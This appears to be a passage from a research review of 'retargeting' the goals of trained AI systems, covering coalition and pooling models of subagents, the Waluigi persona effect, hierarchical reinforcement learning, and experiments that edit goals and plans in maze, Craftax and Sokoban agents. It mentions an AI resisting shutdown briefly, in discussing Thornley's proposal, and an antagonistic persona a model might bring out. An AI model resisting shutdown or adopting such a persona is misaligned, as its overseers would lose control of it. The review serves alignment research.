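The contract changes six mushroom pizzas to pepperoni and leaves everything else the same. Each person's average utility rises from 3.02 to 3.07. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members will keep making such contracts until no more are available, at which point the group acts as if it had a single utility function.

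Wentworth and Lorell list several conditions. The members need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Otherwise they may not agree on fair probabilities, though bets or insurance might help. Negotiations also mustn't break down. Oddly, the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. This makes sense if something else shapes their preferences beforehand, and Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution and gradient descent as candidates. If members do plan ahead when they trade, the contract has to cover how their valuations will change over time.

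Wentworth and Lorell's argument threatened Elliott Thornley's proposal to use gaps in preferences to build an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. In a comment on their post, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one decision rule, under which the agent turns down any option that some member ranks below the current one. He had argued elsewhere that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid needless losses by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives theorems to support the claim that gaps need not lead to strictly dominated strategies, meaning plans that another available plan is sure to beat. If that is right, a coalition can avoid such plans without merging, and the pressure to merge is weaker than Wentworth and Lorell thought.

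The effect of retargeting a coalition depends as much on the contract between its members as on the members themselves. Suppose John and David store their contract as a single ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Engineers then edit David so that he likes mushroom best. If nothing updates the ranking, the pair will still follow it and swap mushroom for anchovy, which neither of them now wants. But engineers who found the ranking could edit it directly and change all the pair's choices at once, which is close to what Wentworth hoped for from retargeting.

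If the members renegotiate after the edit, they reach a compromise between David's new goal and John's old one, so the new goal gets only a share. Merging before the edit therefore helps the engineers, provided that the engineers find the merged goal and the members don't later reopen the agreement.

### Pooling distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a coalition in which every member has a share of influence. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so an agent favours the outcomes it makes likely. They chose this definition because language models learn from text by maximizing log-probability. It fits less closely for models trained further by reinforcement learning, which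 maximizes reward.

Suppose member *i* has distribution *Pᵢ* and weight *βᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. Averaging the members' utilities and converting the result back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool,

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*β*₂ × … × *Pₙ*(*o*)^*βₙ*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights for two members, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling.

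Suppose a coalition has two equally weighted members and three options. One member assigns the options probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other assigns (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which pool to about (0.42, 0.15, 0.42). If engineers retarget the first member to the middle option, changing its probabilities to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the pool becomes about (0.15, 0.42, 0.42). The first and middle options swap shares, but the last option, which the other member favours, keeps its 42%. Even if the retargeted member had nine tenths of the weight, the last option would still have about 14%.

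If any member with some weight gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too, so every such member has a veto. A very small probability has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose the unedited member almost rules out the new target, with the distribution (0.1, 0.001, 0.899). The pool is then about (0.23, 0.07, 0.70). The edited member gives the new target 80%, but the pair choose it only 7% of the time. A linear pool, which averages the probabilities, would give it 40%.

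The unedited member distorts the result in these examples but doesn't oppose the edit, since its own distribution stays the same.

### When every member benefits

Lee and colleagues' main theorems concern when members gain from joining a pool. Member *i* gains if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

E_*P*[log *Pᵢ*] > E_*Pᵢ*[log *Pᵢ*].

With only two outcomes, one member cannot gain without another losing, because the pool's probabilities fall between the members' and at least one member's favourite becomes less likely. The same is true of linear pools with any number of outcomes. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can make every member better off. For example, members with (0.8, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.8, 0.01, 0.19) pool with equal weights to about (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Each member gives the other's second choice a probability of only 0.01,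 so pooling makes their shared favourite more likely and both gain. In the retargeting example, the members have opposite favourites and both lose.

For some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights makes them all better off. But if a distribution can be split into members who all strictly gain, so can every distribution close enough to it. A small change to the whole therefore needn't break up the coalition, although a change of goal may be large. The theorems also cover members that are themselves made of members. Splitting a member into parts that pool back to it leaves the larger pool unchanged, but a member can gain from joining while one of its own parts loses.

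These results don't help engineers identify the members. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents, provided there are at least two. The pool of (0.42, 0.15, 0.42) might come from two members with opposite aims, or from a single planner with no strong preference between the first and last options. Retargeting one of the two members would change only half of the system, whereas retargeting the single planner would change all of it. As with Wentworth's committee, engineers can't tell from observed choices which of these is inside the network.

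### Suppressing an antagonistic persona

Lee and colleagues also apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to have a trait such as helpfulness can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. In their theory, "Luigi" is a benevolent member of the pool and "Waluigi" is a member whose log-probabilities point in the opposite direction.

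Suppose training gives Luigi more weight but can change the pool only slightly, as when developers penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If Luigi's extra weight would change the pool more than is permitted, other changes must cancel part of the effect. By the theorem, the sum of these offsets implies that, under certain conditions, Waluigi's weight must rise.

The conclusion depends mainly on the limit on change. Developers who let the model's behaviour move as far as Luigi's extra weight takes it would need no offset. The paper's simplest case also has a problem as written. It assumes that Waluigi is the only member opposed to Luigi and that no other member loses weight. Since the weights always add up to 1, Waluigi must then lose any weight that Luigi gains. The conclusion can still hold if the weight comes from members that neither favour nor oppose Luigi.

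Lee and colleagues claim that developers can reduce bad behaviour further by deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by strengthening Luigi alone. They prove this for small changes, with both methods under the same limit on how far the model may move. Intuitively, an active Waluigi gives developers an additional direction in which to push the model. The proof doesn't show that developers could bring out a hostile persona safely or get rid of it completely. Lee and colleagues say that their personas are heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not match any circuit in a trained network.

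The theorem's most useful warning for engineers who edit a model's goal is that training the model afterwards to stay close to its old behaviour, perhaps to preserve its skills, may strengthen whatever offsets the new goal.

### Coalitional and hierarchical agency

Richard Ngo, the third author of that paper, has also proposed a more general idea, coalitional agency. In his example, Alice and Bob merge into one agent by averaging their utilities, and each values cake in direct proportion to how much of it they get. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could tip it either way. Ngo finds none of these outcomes satisfactory. He would prefer a theory in which members form a larger agent through procedures they have reason to accept, such as bargaining or voting, and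 remain members afterwards.

The cake example depends on a tenth slice being worth as much as the first. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of the amount, an averaged agent with equal weights divides the cake equally. Alice and Bob could also toss a coin before merging. The example is a weak argument against single goals in general, though it shows how sensitive they can be. If Alice's weight were just over half and engineers retargeted her to give the cake to charity, the merged agent would give away the whole cake, while a coalition that bargained would probably give away part of it. Engineers would prefer the merged agent if they were sure of the new target, but might prefer the coalition if they feared they had chosen badly.

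Jan Kulveit's proposal, hierarchical agency, calls for a theory that treats a whole and its parts as agents at the same time. For example, a company and its employees all have aims. The employees shape what the company does, and the company changes what the employees want through pay, training and habit. Such a theory could in principle predict whether a new goal at the top would reach the members or the members would move the whole back towards its old goal.

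So far, this is more a description of the theory Kulveit wants than a theory engineers could use. The logarithmic pool provides part of that theory because it can represent members within members, but in its formula the members determine the whole and the whole cannot change its members. There is also a risk of seeing agents at every level because the language allows it, when a fixed rule would explain a part's behaviour equally well.

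## What hierarchical reinforcement learning shows about subroutines with their own rewards

Wentworth expects inner searches to receive their goals from the search that calls them, while other researchers expect some inner parts to store goals of their own. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward at more than one level, includes systems of both kinds. Their designers know where each goal is stored, so we can work out how a change at the top affects the levels below. These examples don't settle which design training would produce in a network that nobody divided into levels.

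In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. A subtask is a smaller problem with its own end point, such as leaving a room, and the agent learns a separate policy for it.

### A taxi and its subtasks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. In one example, a taxi on a 25-square grid has to collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and drop them off at one of the same four. The agent loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for a delivery. The whole task calls two subtasks, Get and Put, and both call a third, Navigate(*t*), which drives the taxi to square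 *t*. Get sets *t* to the passenger's location, and Put sets it to the destination.

MAXQ splits the value of calling subtask *a* from a larger task *i* in state *s* into two parts:

*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*).

*V* is what the agent earns while *a* runs, and *C* is what it earns from then until *i* is complete. Suppose the passenger is one square away and wants to go seven squares from there. The taxi loses 2 points during Get, one for the move and one for the pickup, so *V* is −2. It then loses 7 points for driving and 1 for the drop-off and earns 20, so *C* is 12 and the total is 10. If the passenger wants to go only three squares, *C* rises to 16, but Get does the same thing and *V* is still −2. Put passes a different *t* to Navigate, and the taxi drives to the new destination without further learning.

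This works because the taxi has learned to reach all four squares. MAXQ treats each value of *t* as a separate subtask, so the taxi can't drive to a fifth square just because Navigate takes the destination as an input. Navigate also has no input for the penalty on each move. If engineers raised that penalty from 1 point to 3 on some streets, the values stored inside Navigate would be out of date, much like the van's stored preference for fast roads, and the agent would have to relearn them.

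### Best for the subtask and best for the whole

Navigate can end in only one place, so the taxi's position is always predictable when the task that called Navigate resumes. Subtasks with several possible endings are harder to handle, because the ending that is easiest to reach may be a bad starting point for the next subtask. MAXQ lets the programmer score the endings with a pseudo-reward, a number used only while the agent is learning that subtask.

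Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward that the programmer's division of the task allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. Dietterich designed MAXQ for recursive optimality, which is the weaker standard.

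He illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave one room by either of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. The robot can move only north, south or east, so it can't go back once it has left the first room. Suppose, using simpler distances than his, that door 1 is 2 steps away and door 2 is 4 steps away. The goal is 10 steps from door 1 and 3 steps from door 2. The robot loses 1 point per step, and the subtask "leave the room" has a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors. The subtask's policy therefore leads through door 1, and the robot takes 12 steps to reach the goal instead of the 7 it would take through door 2. The overall policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Door 1 is the correct choice by the subtask's own rewards, since losing 2 points is better than losing 4.

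If the goal is *e*₁ steps from door 1 and *e*₂ steps from door 2, door 1 is the right choice whenever

2 + *e*₁ ≤ 4 + *e*₂,

or in other words whenever the goal is at most 2 steps further from door 1 than from door 2. Moving the goal can therefore make the same fixed subtask right. If the goal is 5 steps from door 1 and 4 from door 2, the totals are 7 and 8, and door 1 wins even though door 2 is nearer to the goal.

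The programmer could also correct the subtask for the original goal by setting each door's pseudo-reward to the value of continuing from that door. Dietterich does this for his own maze, where the values are −2 and −6. Here they would be −10 for door 1 and −3 for door 2. The totals are then −2 − 10 = −12 for door 1 and −4 − 3 = −7 for door 2, so the subtask picks door 2. But these pseudo-rewards are set for the old goal and don't change when the goal moves. The last two columns of the table show how many steps each version of the subtask wastes.

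| Goal's distance from door 1 | Goal's distance from door 2 | Total by door 1 | Total by door 2 | Wasted by the plain subtask | Wasted by the corrected subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 0 | 9 |

The corrected subtask works perfectly for the goal it was fitted to but badly when the goal moves to the other side. A model trained for a long time on one goal might contain many subtasks like this, which perform well before an edit because the old goal has shaped them. The plain subtask works for the second and third goals without changing. An engineer who looked only at the edited model could wrongly conclude that the new goal had propagated to that subtask.

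There are several ways to keep such a subtask up to date. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin that guesses the value of each ending, solves the whole problem, replaces the guesses with the values it found, and repeats. It converges on a hierarchically optimal policy, and after a change of goal it would update the subtask to fit the new goal. However, solving the problem repeatedly isn't always faster than solving it without subtasks. A method that takes less computation is to give the agent several copies of the subtask with different pseudo-rewards, such as one that favors door 1 and one that favors door 2, and let the policy for the whole task choose between them.

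The programmer could also pass in the missing information. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ allows this selectively, by turning the relevant facts about the state into parameters of the subtask. If "leave the room" takes the destination as an input, it can learn to use door 2 for some destinations and door 1 for others. This is the case in which Wentworth's view holds, but someone has to decide that the subtask needs the input, or training has to reward a network for providing it.

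### What a subtask gains by ignoring the rest

Dietterich chose the weaker standard because it lets the agent solve each subtask independently of the larger task that called it. Get and Put can then share Navigate, and what the taxi learns about the streets while fetching passengers also helps it deliver them.

It also leaves less to learn. The taxi problem has 500 states, one for each combination of the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination. Navigate needs only the taxi's square and *t*, which makes 25 × 4 = 100 combinations. In Dietterich's experiments, when MAXQ could ignore irrelevant details in this way, it learned much faster than an ordinary method without subtasks. A training process that rewards fast learning or compact networks could therefore favour subroutines that contain little information about the overall goal. These subroutines would be easy to reuse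 after an edit but unable to adjust to the edit.

Subtasks that ignore each other can also trap the robot in a loop. Suppose the robot can move west too, and the programmer ends the second room's subtask when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the first room. The first room's subtask then sends it out again, and the robot goes back and forth forever, even though each subtask succeeds every time it runs. Giving the whole task a new goal would not break the loop, because the whole task can call only these two subtasks. Neither subtask adjusts to what the other does, though from outside they could look like two subagents competing for control of the robot. Dietterich fixes the loop by counting only reaching the goal as success in the second room.

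A subtask normally runs until it ends, which is a problem if the goal changes halfway. MAXQ can avoid this by choosing again from the top of the hierarchy after every action. The higher levels then have to learn values for every state, rather than only for states where a subtask can start or end. Dietterich found that the better policy was often worth the extra learning, even when the goal didn't change.

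### Choosing a routine and sending it a goal

Much of the field uses options, which are policies that come with a rule for when to stop. A top-level policy picks an option, follows it until it stops, and then picks another. In the simple version that Dietterich discusses, the programmer writes each option's policy in full. Agents can also learn their options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, reports that much of the work on learning options first finds an internal reward for each option and then trains the option on it. The top level can choose a different option when its goal changes, but it doesn't give any option a new reward.

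*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) reports that training the options and the top level together often fails in one of two ways. Either one option solves the whole task, or the top level switches option at every step. If one option does everything, retargeting the top level would change nothing, because it has nothing to choose between. If the top level switches at every step, it controls nearly every action, so retargeting it would affect nearly all of the behaviour. Researchers usually add penalties during training to get options of a useful length. A network trained without such penalties might have no clear division between a chooser and its routines.

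In feudal networks, the higher level instead gives the lower level a goal. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea in 1993, with managers that set goals for workers without specifying how to reach them. Vezhnevets and colleagues built a neural version with two modules, a Manager and a Worker. The Manager outputs a goal vector *g*, a direction in which the network's internal description of the state should move over the next ten steps. The Worker chooses every action and earns an internal reward when the state moves in that direction.

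The network adds up the most recent goals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get a short vector *w*. It then calculates the probability of each action as

*π* = softmax(*Uw*),

where *U* is a matrix that the Worker computes from its observations, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The step from goals to *w* has no constant term, so it can't turn every goal into the same nonzero *w*. For this reason, Vezhnevets and colleagues say, the Manager's goal always influences the actions. That guarantees less than it may seem to, because the Worker could respond to a goal by doing something other than what the goal asks for. Only training makes it respond well.

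"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent in which a Manager sets goals and a Worker chooses actions to pursue them. In one test on the submarine game *Seaquest*, a goal that the Manager had produced earlier was held constant for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. So someone outside the system can redirect the Worker without retraining it, at least with goals of a kind it has received before. The paper shows this with a few pictures of the submarine's position and doesn't give a success rate.

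Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide the environment's reward from the lower levels entirely. Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed this and trained the Worker on a weighted sum,

*R* + *αRᴵ*,

where *R* is the return from the game and *Rᴵ* is the return from following the Manager's goals. A version trained on *Rᴵ* alone did better than most of their other variants but worse than the full system. The design that performed best was therefore one in which the Worker had learned partly from the game's own reward. If engineers changed the Manager's goal, the Worker would still respond to *g*, but its way of responding would include whatever had earned points in the old game. The size of this effect is unknown. Vezhnevets and colleagues transferred trained networks to a setting where each action lasted a different length of time, but not to one with a different reward.

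The Manager in a feudal network is harder to retarget than the Worker. *HERAKLES* (2025), which reimplements the design to compare it with a newer one, notes that the original network received only observations of the game and no description of the task. Each network had to learn just one task, so training fixed the overall aim in the Manager's weights. An engineer could easily overwrite *g*, but the Manager would produce another at the next step. The *HERAKLES* version adds a description of the goal as an input. The fact that a model's inner goals arrive as inputs therefore does not show that its outermost goal does too.

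### Old policies under new weights

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) shows how an agent can keep a library of fixed policies and choose which one to use for a new goal. Suppose an agent collects red and blue objects. At each step, the features *φ* count how many of each colour it has just picked up, and the weights *w* give the value of each colour. The reward is *φ* · *w*, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

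The successor features *ψ*^*π*(*s*, *a*) are the totals of red and blue that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows policy *π* afterwards, with later objects counting for less. The value of the policy under any weights is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*^*π*(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

The weights don't appear inside *ψ*, so the agent can revalue an old policy for a new goal by multiplying and adding, with no new learning. To choose an action, it uses generalized policy improvement:

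*π*(*s*) = argmax_*a* max_*i* *ψ*^*πᵢ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

In other words, for each action it finds the stored policy *πᵢ* that would do best after that action, then takes the action with the highest value. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) writes the result as a policy that takes the state and the weights as inputs. The combined system therefore depends on the goal, even though none of the stored policies does.

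Suppose the agent learned one policy when only red objects were worth anything and another when only blue ones were. The new weights are (1, −1), so red objects are still worth 1 point but blue ones are now worth −1. The table gives each policy's expected totals from the starting state.

| Policy | Red | Blue | Value under the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for red | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
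| Learned for blue | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 |
| Never learned | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |

The red policy picks up blue objects on its way because its training gave it no incentive to avoid them. The agent correctly ranks it above the blue policy, but it has never learned a policy that avoids blue objects, which would be better than either. Changing the weights affects which policy the agent chooses but leaves the objective each policy was trained on unchanged. The agent's behavior therefore stays distorted, however long it spends comparing the two stored policies.

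The agent may still recover some of the missing 0.3, because it chooses again in every state. It could step around a blue object and then return to the red policy, if the successor features predict more reward for doing so. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy is never worse than the best stored one, and is strictly better when no single stored policy is best everywhere.

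They also bound the loss compared with the best possible policy for the new goal. With exact values, it is at most

2/(1 − *γ*) × *φ*_max × min_*j* ‖*w* − *wⱼ*‖,

where *γ* is the discount applied to each later step, *φ*_max is the largest size of the feature vector, and the last term is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones for which the agent has a policy. The new weights (1, −1) are at a distance of 1 from (1, 0) and about 2.24 from (0, 1). If *γ* is 0.9 and the agent can pick up only one object at a time, the bound is 20. The real loss is at most 0.3 if the unlearned policy is the best there is, so the guarantee is too loose to be much use here. What it does establish is that the loss shrinks towards zero as the new goal approaches one the agent has already learned. For retargeting, this favours models that trained on a wide range of goals.

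In one experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 targets also did well on 8 others. The features were the distances to all 12 targets (with the sign reversed), so the arm had already been predicting its distance to the untrained targets. A model that had learned to deliver parcels quickly might make no predictions about something its new goal depends on. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) gives guarantees even for goals that the features can't express exactly.

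In another experiment, an agent in a four-room maze collected three kinds of object whose values changed every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than double that of another method that also reused old policies. But the agent learned a new policy after each change, so the result shows how useful old policies are as a starting point, not how well they serve a new goal by themselves.

### Routines inside a model that only predicted actions

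People designed the levels in all of these systems. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable routines in autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured squares in a set order, some moving on a grid and others controlling a simulated four-legged robot. They then trained models to predict each next action in these recordings, which contained no rewards or goal labels.

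To see whether the models had learned the subgoals anyway, the researchers froze the weights and added a correction about halfway through the layers. If *e* is the vector of activations there, a controller *U* changes it to

*e* + *Ue*.

They first used the true labels to train one controller for each subgoal. Switching these controllers on in the right order was enough to complete longer sequences, in orders that had never occurred in training, with a high success rate.

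The next experiment used no labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce the controllers. It generates a short code *z*, a decoder turns the code into a controller, and a switch determines at each step whether to keep the current code or take a new one. During this stage the metacontroller also received the rest of each recording as input, because an agent's first few steps often fit several destinations. The switch learned to change codes almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed, although no labels marked those changes.

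For a new task, Kobayashi and colleagues kept the model, the decoder and the switch fixed and trained only a policy that picks codes. On the grid, the agent had to visit 12 squares in order and earned a reward only for completing the whole sequence. The recordings covered sequences of 6. Sampling one action at a time from the original model succeeded about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning on that model failed. The policy that picks codes reached a high success rate. Each reported curve is the median of 30 runs, from 10 pretrained models with 3 metacontrollers each.

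The researchers also tested whether a code keeps the same meaning in different situations. They collected codes that were active when the robot reached a particular colour and inserted them into runs with different layouts. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. The robot sometimes turned round to reach it, which the experts in the recordings rarely did. In a harder test, using a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the right code raised success from 10% to 24%.

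Changing the code given to these controllers redirects the robot, even in the middle of a run. But each code stands for the same subgoal whatever the overall task is, and the task's reward doesn't affect what the code does. The switch doesn't receive the task's reward either. If a new task required the robot to start turning towards blue and stop halfway, the code-picking policy would have to wait until the switch allowed a change. As with the stored policies of Barreto and colleagues, a new goal at the top changes which routines run and in what order, but doesn't change the routines themselves.

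The injection results are modest, since even with the right code the robot missed the target in most runs. Kobayashi and colleagues still think the gains are significant, because they took the codes from other layouts and from a noisy sampling process. They caution that the environments are simple and that the method needs testing on larger models. They also added a new top level and trained it by reward, whereas retargeting in Wentworth's sense would mean finding a goal inside the model and replacing it. They did find that the model had behaviour directed at subgoals, and that a small change in activations could trigger it.

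When the model was trained together with the metacontroller instead of being frozen first, the switch usually changed codes only once, at the very start, and the system failed to learn the new tasks. This is close to the failure in which a single option does everything. In the robot experiments, joint training began from the same pretrained model, so the subgoals were already there, and further training made them unusable as separate routines. Engineers who edit the top of a network and then keep training all of it might lose the routines they hoped to reuse.

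## Experiments that changed goals and plans inside trained game-playing networks

Designers of hierarchical systems usually decide where each goal is stored. A network that learns a game without such a design has no labelled goal, so researchers have to find its goal or plan before they can change it. Several teams have tried this with small networks that play maze, puzzle and survival games.

### Goals, plans and scoring rules

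Discussions of retargeting often conflate three kinds of edit. Suppose a mouse is taking the shortest route through a maze to some cheese. Editing its goal would send it to a different square. Editing its plan would make it turn left at the next junction while still heading for the cheese. Editing its scoring rule would make it choose its route to the cheese by a different standard, such as the fewest turns.

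Wentworth's idea of a goal includes both the destination and the scoring rule. A network may store these separately, so engineers could change one and miss the other. Editing the plan changes neither, so the search may undo the edit at the next step.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes to find cheese. The network receives an image of the maze and gives a probability for each move. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

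The team collected about 5,200 mazes in which the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for distant cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. This fits shard theory, which the study's supervisor, Alex Turner, had helped develop.

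To find the cheese goal, the team looked at the activations about halfway through the network. These form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. In 11 channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed the move in 11%, so the channels also carry a little information about other things.

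The simplest edit set a single number in one of these channels to a large positive value at a chosen position. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this more exactly, the team removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₜ*)^(1/*t*),

where *p*₁ to *pₜ* are the probabilities of the *t* correct moves on the direct path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, *P* averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

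These figures are averages per move, not success rates. On a ten-move path with *P* = 0.695, the mouse would have a 2.6% chance of making all ten moves without a pause or wrong turn, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests the network also tracks the cheese in ways the team hadn't found.

The mouse's old attraction to the top-right corner survived the edits. Edits became less effective the further the target was from the path to that corner. When the team copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. They also built a "top-right vector" by subtracting the activations for an ordinary maze from those for a version with a path further into the corner. Adding the vector strengthened the attraction, but subtracting it did not weaken it. A fixed attraction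 would explain these results, so they are evidence of distortion, not opposition.

This was a limited edit to a goal. The mouse behaved as if the cheese had moved, so the edit may have changed the network's information about the maze more than what the network seeks. The study also doesn't show that the network searches through possible routes, so we can't infer from it what a search would do with a new goal.

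### An attempt inspired by Wentworth's proposal

*Searching for Goals* describes a direct attempt at retargeting, apparently the same one described in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. It is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps to complete a list of achievements. The game requires many intermediate goals, so the experimenters hoped it would encourage the agent to learn long-range reasoning that they could direct at different goals.

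They first looked for goals in the activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but so did probes that received only the agent's observations of the game. If an agent has a pickaxe and is standing next to coal, for example, its next goal is fairly obvious from the observations alone. The probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that the agent represented its goals. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations also didn't make it pursue different goals.

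The other method edited weights. The experimenters trained a copy of the agent for 50 million more steps with a different reward, such as points only for killing cows. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to score as well as the retrained copy on the new task, averaged over 1,000 games.

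Transplanting the weights is closer to changing a scoring rule than a destination, because the weights may affect how attractive each action is to the agent. But the experimenters thought the weights probably strengthened immediate responses, such as collecting nearby coal. They found no long-range reasoning they could redirect, and no common set of goal weights they could point at any goal they chose.

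The small number of weights is also less striking than it looks, because the extra training penalised changes to the weights, which encouraged the agent to learn the new task by changing only a few. And the method requires training to produce the new behaviour before it can be transplanted, while retargeting was meant to avoid that training.

### Finding a plan in Sokoban

Clearer evidence of search comes from agents trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. *Searching for Goals* notes that retargeting is infeasible in the Sokoban agents because every level has the same objective. Researchers have edited the agents' plans instead.

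Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over from one move to the next. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network learned from reward over 250 million moves, without being programmed to search or given a model of the game.

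Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan one square at a time, and trained probes to find two concepts:

- **Agent Approach Direction** records whether the agent will step onto a square later in the game and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
- **Box Push Direction** records whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

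Both concepts have five possible values: the four directions and "never". Unlike in Craftax, the probes did much better here than probes that received only the board. Together, the decoded values for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for a few steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

Longer problems needed more of this time. In one set of levels, the agent had to avoid blocking the entrance to a corridor that had another box at its far end. It solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without pausing, but needed three pauses to do the same with 14-square corridors. We would expect this if the network extends its plan backwards from the end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

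### Making the agent take the long way round

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues used the vectors the probes had learned. Adding the vector for "up" to a square's 32 numbers pushes the network towards representing that square as "up".

The researchers tried this on two sets of 200 levels. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally takes the short one. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares on the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. The edit was similar but used the vectors for Box Push Direction. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the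 edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, learned vectors | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, learned vectors | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often in some cases, perhaps because any disturbance on the short path can make the agent leave it. Their success also varied widely between sets. The learned vectors did better in every comparison, most clearly in layer 3.

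These were edits to the plan. The agent still put every box on a target, which was required for the attempt to count, so its goal had not changed.

### Whether the rest of the plan re-forms

Bush and colleagues edited only the first square of the long route into the network's plan, and the network planned the rest. In their examples, the plan they decoded four steps later contained the longer route, including squares they hadn't edited. In the Box-Shortcut levels, the agent also had to walk to the correct side of the box for each push, though the edit concerned only the box. So at least some of the plan changed to fit the edit.

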